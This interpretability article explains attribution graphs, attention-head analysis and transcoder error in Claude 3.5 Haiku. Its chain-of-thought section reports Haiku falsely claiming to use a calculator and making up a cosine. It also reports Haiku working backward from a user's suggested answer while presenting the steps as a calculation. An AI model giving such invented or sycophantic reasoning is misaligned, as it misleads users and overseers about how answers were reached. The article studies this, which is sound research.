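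Researchers can use the groups to match "Texas" in one graph with "California" in another, but the method doesn't combine the two into a general graph for state capitals. Birardi and Paulo also tuned the rules by hand and tested them only on factual questions with one intermediate step. In arithmetic, four or five probes may well be too few to distinguish a "_6 + _9" feature from a feature for sums ending in 5.

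## Judging whether 18+5=23: what fixed attention patterns leave out

Claude 3.5 Haiku can check sums as well as compute them. It replies "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. 18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. When judging a finished sum, it seems to rely less on building up features for the answer than it did for 36+59, and more on where its attention heads attend. An ordinary attribution graph treats these attention patterns as given.

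### Two answers copied from the prompt

Two simpler prompts show how much this can leave out. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge directly from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", so the model copied the name from earlier in the text. The graph doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another, because the graph treats the weight that each attention head gave to "Sally" as a constant.

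The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph has an edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. A model that had picked "B" at random could have produced the same edge. This is a factual question, like the Dallas prompt about the capital of Texas, so the failure isn't confined to arithmetic. But the Dallas prompt required the model to transform what it had read, while here it only has to select one of three letters already in the prompt.

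*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to two omissions. Each edge adds up the effects of all the attention heads that carried information between two features, without recording which heads these were. The graph also includes the heads' OV circuits but not their QK circuits, so it doesn't record why the heads attended where they did. For the same reasons, the graph for a harder math problem with a hint from the user doesn't explain the model's attention to the hint.

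### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues call their remedy for the missing QK circuit QK attribution. A head computes its attention pattern in two stages, and the method works on the first. Call the position that receives information the query position, and the position that supplies it the key position. For each such pair, the head computes an attention score from the two residual streams, x(q) and x(k):

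score = (W_Q x(q)) · (W_K x(k)) = x(q)ᵀ W_QK x(k)

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and W_QK is shorthand for W_Qᵀ W_K. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each stream when the other is fixed, so doubling x(q) alone doubles the score.

Now suppose that a set of features describes each stream as a sum, with a constant bias b and an error e for whatever the features miss:

x(q) = Σ a(i) f(i) + b + e(q)

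x(k) = Σ c(j) f(j) + b + e(k)

Here f(i) is the direction of a feature, and a(i) and c(j) are activations at the query and key positions. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

score = Σ a(i) c(j) [ f(i)ᵀ W_QK f(j) ] + terms containing b + terms containing e

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and the researchers list the pairs by size. The bias terms can also matter. For example, if the query-side bias interacts strongly with a "first name" feature on the key side, the head tends to attend to names regardless of the current word. The sum also has error terms, which are the counterpart of error nodes.

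With invented numbers, the score that a head gives to "Sally" from the second "Aunt" might break down like this:

| At "Aunt" (query) | At "Sally" (key) | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt", activation 2 | "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 3 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt", activation 2 | "first name", activation 1 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| bias | "first name", activation 1 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
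| all terms with an error | | | 0.3 |

The score is 4, and three quarters of it comes from one readable pair. But a score is not yet an attention weight. In the second stage, the head applies a softmax, which makes all the positions compete:

attention to k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all available positions

Suppose only two other positions are available, each with a score of 1. "Sally" then receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.91 of the attention. If the text also mentions another aunt, whose name gets a score of 5, the denominator grows by 148.4 and the share for "Sally" falls to 0.26. Its score is still 4 and the table is unchanged, so nothing in the table explains the drop. A large term can also be irrelevant if it adds the same amount to every score, because that leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

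Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for keeping attention away from other positions. This problem was still unsolved in May 2026. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, points out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher. The researchers had studied only one pair of positions at a time, which hides this kind of logic.

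### Why Haiku attended to "Sally" and to "1945"

To choose which heads to examine with QK attribution, the researchers measure how much each head contributed to a given edge. They call this the head loading, and they examine the heads with the highest loadings.

For the "Sally" output, a small set of heads carried most of the effect. Their QK attributions suggest two overlapping rules, one to attend to any name and another to attend specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. The second rule can only work if the residual stream at "Sally" already encodes that Sally is an aunt. Other heads add this information by copying "Aunt" forward one token. In these heads, features for first names at "Sally" interact with features for titles at the preceding "Aunt" (the title features are also active on "Mr.").

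Researchers already knew this general mechanism as induction, in which a model predicts B when A appears again after an earlier sequence A B. QK attribution also shows which features the match depends on, and there can be several at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features at the end of the prompt match "token after 'Mary'" features, and separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak, so no single pair of features accounts for the score.

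The steering test on the "Aunt Sally" prompt was well targeted because Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only as inputs to the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The OV circuits could still have copied "Sally" unchanged. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt, as expected if those features determine where the heads attend.

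The graph for the French version of "the opposite of 'small'" had a similar gap. It contained edges from "small" to "large" but didn't show what caused the reversal. A limited group of heads carried these edges, and "opposite" features on the query side helped direct their attention. When the researchers inhibited these features, Haiku began to produce words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible".

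On the World War II question, the important heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias makes them favor correct answers on any prompt, and features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthen this effect. The researchers then steered the "correct answer" features on the key side, removing them from option B and, in some runs, adding them to A or C. They report that Haiku's answer changed in ways that confirmed the mechanism.

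This leaves open how 1945 was marked as correct. Based on the graph, the mark seems to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes obscure the inputs that cross from one token to another, and the researchers couldn't trace the mechanism further. So even with attention explained, the graph doesn't show the step where Haiku uses its knowledge of history.

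### Checking a banana and a sum

To study how Haiku judges statements, Kamath and colleagues asked it "The color of a banana is yellow?", to which it answers "Yes", and then changed "yellow" to "red", to which it answers "No". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

They traced back from "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" on the other prompt to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active on only one of the two prompts. Both received strong inputs from the word "banana", and many of the input features were generic ones for nouns. The inputs varied a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained why yellow and red led to different answers.

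The heads that carried the inputs did differ. What the researchers named concordance heads carried them on the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried them on the red prompt. QK attribution showed that a "yellow" feature at the colour word and a "banana" feature at "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The comparison between the fruit and the colour therefore takes place in the QK circuits. An ordinary attribution graph shows only that "banana" led to "plausible" on one prompt and to "discordant" on the other.

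The researchers tested this account on the yellow prompt by steering: they strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the query-side input to the two groups of heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. This is strong evidence for the mechanism on that prompt, because the steering left "yellow" available to the rest of the model.

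Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also flip the answer, but turning a "No" into a "Yes" with concordance heads took more scaling than turning a "Yes" into a "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise dismiss 24×4 = 1023331 without multiplying. Their suggestion fits the asymmetry, but they don't identify the separate aspects.

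The evidence for "18+5=23?" is observational. The same heads behaved as they had on the banana prompts. From "23", the concordance heads attended more to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads attended more to it when the sum was wrong. At "23", QK attribution found features for numbers separated by an interval of 5. These features raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores when paired with the "5" in 18+5, and did the opposite when paired with the "6" in 18+6.

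On this account, Haiku recognizes that 18 and 23 are five apart and checks whether the second addend is 5, rather than calculating 18+5 and comparing the result with 23. This is still arithmetic, since noticing the interval amounts to subtraction. Kamath and colleagues note that studies of open models have also found separate mechanisms for computing and validating answers.

They report no steering test for the sum, though, and the shared heads are only indirect support. One could replace the "interval of 5" features at "23" with features for an interval of 6 and see whether Haiku then rejects 18+5=23. Without such a test, these features might accompany the real check without being part of it. The lack of evidence that Haiku calculates the answer is also only weak evidence that it doesn't, because features for 23 or 24 could be hidden in the error nodes. Both prompts also use a small second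 number and a familiar interval, so it is unknown whether Haiku judges 47+38=85 by recognizing an interval of 38.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution depends on head loadings, which are very hard to compute in an ordinary transcoder graph. An edge may connect features many layers apart, and information can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer in between. In a hypothetical model with 10 heads per layer, that gives 11 options per layer, so there are 1,331 routes across three layers and about 26 billion across ten, even before counting the tokens at which the information could stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. The original graphs avoid it by computing only the total over all routes, which doesn't require listing them.

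Kamath and colleagues' solution is to put nodes at every layer, so that an edge can pass through at most one head. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and connect the features of adjacent layers. The loading of head h on the edge from feature s to feature t is then

loading(h) = a(s) a(t) × [ f(t)ᵀ O_h V_h f(s) ] × attention_h

The a's are the two activations. The bracket measures how closely the output of the head's OV circuit for s aligns with t, and the last factor is the head's attention from t's position to s's position. Several heads in the same layer may contribute to the same edge, each with its own loading, and these loadings add up.

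The drawback is that effects through the MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are. The researchers therefore use a gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change. For example, the gradient through a neuron just below its threshold is zero, even though a slightly stronger input would switch it on. Kamath and colleagues warn that edges computed this way may be uninterpretable or apply only very close to the prompt.

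They had tried two alternatives. One added autoencoder features for each attention layer's output to the usual transcoder graph. The other used multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that move between tokens along a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Both kept edges short, but reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They chose less reliable edges through the MLPs over graphs that explained very little, which seems reasonable.

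### Backup heads and word order

Steering the "Aunt Sally" prompt required changing roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that heads compensate for each other, so when one stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to. In support of this, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

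Any experiment on a single head is hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. If disabling a head changes nothing, that head may still have contributed to the answer on the original prompt, with a backup taking over in the experiment. Head loadings don't reveal these backups, because a head that wasn't attending on the original prompt has no loading there. Freezing the attention patterns prevents compensation, but it also keeps the model from behaving as it normally would.

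The method also largely leaves out position. If a text mentions two aunts, the model should presumably attend to the more recent one, but the list of feature pairs doesn't show how it would pick her. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the matrices W_Q and W_K depending on a token's position. Part of the attention score then depends on positions that aren't in the residual stream, and so aren't in any feature. Kamath and colleagues say the method can be extended to such models, but leave the role of position in induction for future work.

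### What the same heads do on other text

To test whether a head that selects the right option on one prompt does something different elsewhere, Luger and colleagues ran Haiku's heads over a broad sample of text. None of the examples that most activated the answer-selection head was a multiple-choice question. The head also worked on sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue, with different features each time. In every case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied what was stored there.

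The researchers' best guess is that this is a single general behaviour that includes multiple choice. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and can't describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest. If they are right, the "correct answer" rule from the World War II prompt was accurate but much too narrow, like the account of addition drawn from the single prompt 36+59.

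A clearer example is an early-layer head that attends from the end of a year to its beginning, because the model splits years like 1776 into "1" and "776". QK attributions for individual years suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested consecutive years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions hadn't shown this cutoff, and the researchers don't explain it.

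Another of their heads, like the discordance heads, attends to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was far messier on ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", apparently because an earlier head had copied features for Zambia there. When the researchers changed Ivory Coast to Zambia, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

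The account of the concordance and discordance heads still needs this kind of test, first on many controlled sentences and then on ordinary text. These heads weren't among the four in the study.

### Replacing the attention layers

Frozen attention remains common and is reasonable for some questions. For instance, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) holds attention fixed to examine how a model transforms stored information after attention has delivered it. To explain why attention delivered that information, researchers have looked for an attention-layer equivalent of the transcoders used for MLPs.

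Anthropic's early attempts had mixed results. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a replacement layer with many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the layer was too difficult to train. Adding autoencoder features for the output of attention layers was easier but helped less than they had hoped, because a reader could often have guessed the new features from the old graph. These features also couldn't explain attention patterns, even in principle.

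Jermyn and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the patterns using matched pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys. In the simplest version, where each feature was a single direction, they couldn't do this accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that single directions are too simple. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space where queries and keys interact into components with a few dimensions each. Scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these components.

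Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to imitate the attention layers of two open models. Each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, while its Lorsa replacement has about 32,000, of which 128 are active on any token. Each Lorsa head writes along only one direction, so its activation is a scalar, much like that of a transcoder feature. The replacement has 512 million parameters per layer, compared with 64 million in the original.

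On "36+62=", Lorsa describes how both numbers are transferred to the "=" sign, a step that the addition graphs took as given. Three heads handle each number. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Haiku's transcoder features showed the same kind of overlapping, approximate clues, though Lorsa's heads are in a different model and a different kind of layer.

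But Lorsa is better at explaining what information heads move than why they attend where they do. He et al. couldn't simplify the QK circuits without losing accuracy, so each circuit is still as large as an original one, and 128 Lorsa heads share it. They also report that most of the heads are inactive and that a significant error remains. This error correlates with the error of autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same things.

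Luger and colleagues raise a related objection. If a head copies many kinds of content, as induction heads do, a method that allows only one output direction per unit has to split a single behaviour into many pieces. Transcoders have a similar problem with the rotating dial.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether attention needs to be taken apart in this way. The argument for doing so is that models may spread one attention behaviour over several heads, as they spread concepts over neurons. In work by He and colleagues, about a quarter of the learned units were spread over multiple heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. These statistical signs are fairly strong, but Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example,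 in a real language model, of a behaviour that becomes clear only when the heads are viewed together.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders to form what it calls a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Attention units appear as triangles among the round transcoder features, and selecting one lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. The graph itself can therefore help explain why a unit attends where it does. However, Neuronpedia gives no replacement or completeness scores. Error nodes have two sources because the method approximates the attention layers as well as the MLPs, and errors of this kind led Kamath and colleagues to turn away from similar designs.

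### Retraining a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of improving the tool. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they trained finished models further to use as few attention connections as possible. They gave every connection between two tokens a gate that opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key. A closed gate passes nothing, whereas ordinary attention gives even irrelevant tokens a small weight. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss within a chosen limit.

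| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after retraining | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. A rise of 0.04 means the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on average (in the geometric mean), which is a small drop after removing more than 99% of the connections. OLMo also largely kept its performance on a set of benchmarks.

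The team then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. To find which heads contribute to an edge, they blocked one head at a time and measured how much of the edge disappeared, so they didn't have to list every route. This took several hours per graph on the ordinary model but only minutes on the sparse one, because closed connections don't need to be tested. Accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model.

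For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", while the ordinary model needed more than forty. Features for both "opposite" and "large" drove the key side of the five heads. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results on antonyms.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small, old model. Training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B was too expensive, so nobody knows whether its graphs would simplify as much. A graph of the sparse model also may not explain the original model. Retraining may have kept the original mechanism and removed clutter around it, or it may have replaced that mechanism with another that gives the same answers.

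In a toy experiment in the same paper, Draye and colleagues trained two tiny models to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention connections to make its attention sparse. The sparse model first attends to the digits to be added, then to the carry if there is one. The other model spreads its attention so widely that its method is unreadable. Both models add correctly, but that doesn't prove that the second model uses the carrying method visible in the sparse one.

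## Computing a large cosine: reconstruction error and paths that cannot be seen

Haiku can add 36 and 59 while producing a single token, but the cosine of 23,423 is too hard for it. When asked for it, Haiku writes out a few steps and gives an answer anyway. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought, and call the chain unfaithful if the model didn't use those steps to get its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine one faithful chain of thought from Haiku and two unfaithful ones.

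In one unfaithful case, the graph contains a path from an answer the user had suggested, which is good evidence of unfaithfulness. In the other, Haiku's written steps include a calculation that doesn't appear in the graph. This is much weaker evidence, because a calculation that the transcoder failed to capture would also be missing.

### Three routes to the same digit

All three prompts ask for floor(5x), which is 5 times x rounded down to a whole number. They also tell Haiku to think step by step but be brief. In two of them, the user claims they worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

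| x | User's suggested answer | What Haiku wrote for x | Haiku's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sqrt(0.64) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| cos(23423) | none | −0.8939 | −5 |
| cos(23423) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

Each time, Haiku wrote an 8 straight after the decimal point, and the researchers traced a graph back from that token.

For the square root, features for 64 and for the square-root sign activate features for taking a root. These lead to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which leads to the output. Haiku's written steps match the graph.

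When the prompt suggested no answer for the cosine, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The simplified graph contains features labelled "0" and "0.x", but nothing that resembles computing a cosine. These features could explain why Haiku wrote a digit after "0.", but not why that digit was 8. The researchers conclude that Haiku was probably guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

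When the user suggests that the answer is 4, the graph shows Haiku working backwards from that answer to the cosine. Haiku had already written that it would multiply the cosine by 5. Features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, which feed into a feature for "4/5 → 0.8" and then the output. Haiku chose a cosine that would lead to the user's answer, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

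The true value is easy to check. In radians, 23,423 is 3,727 full turns plus 5.568, and the cosine of 5.568 is about 0.755. Five times that is about 3.78, so the correct answer is 3. (In degrees, the number is 65 full turns plus 23 degrees, which gives 4.60 and an answer of 4. The user would then be right, but Haiku took the number to be in radians when it had no suggestion to follow.)

Haiku's unaided −0.8939 therefore has the wrong sign, but its 0.8 happens to be the true cosine rounded to one decimal place. Someone who saw only the text might conclude that Haiku had calculated the cosine correctly and rounded it too early.

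### Tests of the suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues tested the backward path by suppressing its five groups of features, one at a time, at five times their original strength. Before steering, Haiku gave "8" a probability of 67% and "9" a probability of 13%. In all five tests, "8" stopped being the most likely token. "4" replaced it in three tests, with probabilities between 80% and 97%, and "9" and "3" replaced it in one test each. Haiku would write "4" if it copied the user's number without dividing it by 5, so those three results are suggestive. Suppressing a group also weakened the groups after it, though the steering method guarantees some of that weakening.

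Changing the user's suggestion was a simpler test and gave a clearer result. Haiku adjusted the cosine each time:

| Suggested answer | Cosine Haiku wrote | Cosines that would give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to just under 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to just under 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 to just under 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 to just under 1 |

Because the last step rounds down, a range of cosines would have led to each suggested answer. Haiku always wrote the lowest value in that range, which is exactly the suggested answer divided by 5. This fits the division in the graph very well and rules out the idea that 0.8 was a rounded calculation of the true cosine.

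When the user suggested 3, Haiku again worked backward, using 0.6 for the cosine instead of the true value of 0.755. Its final answer was correct, so checking only final answers would have missed the problem.

The square-root prompt gave the opposite result. Haiku kept to 0.8 and 4 whatever the user suggested. With some suggestions, it wrote that its original calculation had been wrong but still gave the correct answer.

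A researcher could have found the dependence on the user's suggestion, and probably the division too, just by changing the prompt. The graph shows where the division happens, and it could also have given someone the idea for the test. Lindsey and colleagues didn't need it for that, because they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They describe the example as somewhat artificial and point out that it doesn't simulate a harder audit, where nobody knows what to look for.

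### Why error nodes weaken only one of the findings

Error nodes are separate terms in the sum of a feature's inputs. In an invented example, a "say 8" feature receives 6 from the "4/5 → 0.8" feature and 4 from error nodes. Nobody knows what produced the 4, but finding out wouldn't change the 6. Error nodes therefore limit how much of the output the path explains, but they don't remove the path. The path could still be an artifact of the transcoder, which is why the researchers also tested it in the original model.

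Suppose that in the graph without a suggested answer, "say 8" receives 6 from features for decimals and 4 from error nodes. The 4 could come from a real attempt to compute the cosine or from other features for decimals that the transcoder never learned, and the graph would look the same either way.

Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out computation they don't see. Their example is that Haiku might make a guess informed by statistics, because the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be close to 1 or −1 than to 0. The first decimal digit of such a cosine is 9 about 29% of the time and 8 only about 12% of the time. Haiku wrote an 8, so it didn't pick the most likely digit, but one answer is too little evidence to exclude a weaker bias.

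Even a small amount of hidden computation can also matter. In the prompt with a suggested answer, "8" was about five times as likely as "9", so their scores differed by about 1.6 before the model converted them to probabilities. Features that promote digits in general raise both scores without changing this difference. They still count as explained influence in a replacement score, so a graph can have a high replacement score while omitting whatever decided between the two digits.

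The square-root prompt is a partial control. It shows that the transcoder can represent a calculation in this kind of text, so the graph isn't always empty. But the square root of 64 is a familiar fact that takes one step to recall, while finding the cosine of 23,423 would require subtracting thousands of full turns and then taking the cosine of the remainder. A transcoder might capture the square root but none of those steps.

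How much an empty graph should change anyone's mind depends on how often the method misses a calculation that is really there:

odds after = odds before × P(empty graph | calculation) / P(empty graph | no calculation)

The "odds" are the odds that the model did the calculation. Suppose we initially put the chance that it did at 20%, and the graph is always empty when there is no calculation. If the method misses 70% of real calculations, an empty graph lowers the chance from 20% to about 15%. If it misses only 10%, the chance falls to about 2%. These miss rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Researchers could measure it by collecting problems that the model demonstrably solves in a single step and counting how often the graph shows the solution.

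The better evidence that Haiku guessed the unaided cosine comes from outside the graph. Haiku had no calculator, the calculation is very hard to do in one step, and the answer had the wrong sign.

Lindsey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety. They write that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model with present methods would be only a "very modest update" against the model being dangerous, since researchers might well have missed it.

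A missing connection between two visible features is more informative than a missing feature. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, they found relatively few pairs with little influence in the graph but a large effect in the experiment. So if a graph contains a feature for the user's 4 and a feature for "say 8" with no path between them, the two are probably not closely connected. But this test covers only features that the transcoder has learned, so it can't detect a cosine calculation that has no features.

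### What made Haiku use the suggestion

The graph shows what Haiku did with the user's 4 but not why it attended to the 4. The square-root prompt contained the same suggestion, and Haiku worked out the root anyway. A full explanation would account for this difference. Perhaps some mechanism in the model detects when a problem is too hard and switches the model to using the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved. Their method can't test this because it freezes the attention patterns, but QK attribution could in principle.

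The missing explanation has nothing to do with error nodes. Even a transcoder that reconstructed every MLP output perfectly would leave it out.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be an important part of an explanation. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, plays, Haiku apologizes that it can't find him. According to Lindsey and colleagues, "can't answer" features are active by default when Haiku responds to a user, and features for familiar people and known answers switch them off. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a sport, most often chess.

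For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are mostly inactive, which is part of why Haiku answers "Basketball". An ordinary graph of that answer would omit these features. The researchers noticed them by comparing the two prompts.

Something similar may have happened with the cosine, since Haiku could have replied that it couldn't calculate it. Comparing the prompt with one where Haiku does decline might reveal which features must be inactive for it to make up a number. But a researcher would have to guess a useful comparison, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method is supposed to have the advantage of not needing a hypothesis. They have no general way to pick the relevant inactive features from tens of millions.

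### How much the transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoders have a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Normalizing usually means dividing the squared error by the variance of the true output. If that is the measure used here, Haiku's transcoder misses about a fifth of the variance in the MLP layers' output. Because the measure is squared, the typical length of the missing part is √0.217, or 47%, of the typical length of the variation in the output.

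The open transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B are in the same range, explaining 70 to 80% of the variance.

These figures are averages, so the error on an unusual token in an unusual prompt could be much larger. They also don't measure whether the missing part is important. A 2% error that contained the step a researcher was looking for would be a more serious problem than a 20% error made up of small inaccuracies in thousands of irrelevant features.

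Running the replacement model without error nodes is a more demanding test because nothing corrects its mistakes. The 50% match for the 18-layer model came from a test that left out easy tokens, so the match on ordinary text is presumably higher. However, the 18-layer model's reconstruction error is only about half of Haiku's.

Errors also build up along the paths of a graph, which is probably why the per-layer transcoder had a lower replacement score than the cross-layer one on the prompt about examiner interviews (0.37 versus 0.61).

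Lowering the reconstruction error doesn't always improve other measures. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues describe per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 with an added skip connection, a direct linear route from the layer's input to its output. The skip connection reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't raise the replacement score. The researchers suspect that it passes along errors from earlier layers. They also trained transcoders further to make the whole replacement model behave more like the original. This brought its output probabilities closer to the original's but, to their surprise, again didn't improve the replacement scores.

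*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against sparse replacements built from a model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based versions. But when the replacements ran as whole models, the transcoders' output probabilities were substantially further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based version. A figure like 21.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well a replacement model would work without corrections.

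### How error compounds with depth

Error nodes make the local replacement model match the original model on the original prompt, but they stay fixed when earlier activations change. In the original model, the part of the computation that the transcoder misses would change too.

Suppose each of two layers multiplies its input by 3, and the transcoder captures only a multiplication by 2. With an input of 1, the true outputs are 3 and 9. The transcoder gives 2 in the first layer, so the error node adds 1. In the second layer it gives 2 × 3 = 6, so the error node adds 3. The two models now agree exactly. Then a researcher doubles the input and leaves the error nodes as they were:

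| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, after layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Local replacement, after layer 1 | 3 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 |
| Original, after layer 2 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Local replacement, after layer 2 | 9 | 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 | 4 |

After one layer, the local replacement model shows two thirds of the true change. After two layers it shows four ninths, and after five layers it would show about 13%.

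Real models are less regular, but the same tendency appeared when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4, and both became much worse over further layers.

They tried altering an earlier feature, pushing along the direction that a feature reads, and pushing in a random direction. For all three, the similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic of the three, because random directions may have little effect on the model, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

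The direction of the response became inaccurate gradually, but its size did so much faster. The suspected cause is the frozen normalization denominators. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the denominator, which limits the effect. In the local replacement model, the denominator stays at its old value, so the effect can keep growing.

Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders on direction. Their error in size was lower after one layer, but for the largest per-layer transcoders it then accumulated slightly faster than with cross-layer ones, perhaps because cross-layer features provide shorter routes.

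Most of the steering experiments came out as the graphs predicted, which seems to conflict with these results, but those experiments are a much easier test. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features together and checked only whether later groups went up or down. They also tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph makes far more detailed predictions about how much each feature affects every other feature. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse".

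So the steering tests support the general outline of the backward path from the user's 4 to Haiku's 0.8, but not precise claims about how much each step contributed, especially between features many layers apart.

### What error nodes contain

An error node is an unlabeled list of numbers, so researchers know little about its contents. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing computation "dark matter" and attribute it partly to their transcoders being too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. Errors should be largest on unusual text, since transcoders are trained on little of it. On one prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's response.

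*Circuit-Diff* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it starts from a known change. It uses MEMIT to replace a fact the model has learned by editing its weights, then builds attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06. The edit also affected scores on paraphrases of those prompts, but hardly changed them on prompts about neighbouring facts.

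This suggests that error nodes absorb specific knowledge that the transcoder never learned. It also shows that a high completeness score can be misleading, since completeness barely changed when the model gained knowledge that the transcoder couldn't represent. But an edited fact is artificial, and the errors in an unedited model may be of a different kind.

Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activity didn't restore the replacement score. That training used general encyclopedia text, which would seldom mention the edited fact, so a transcoder may still be able to capture the new knowledge. The result suggests that more training on general text is a slow way to learn a feature for something rare.

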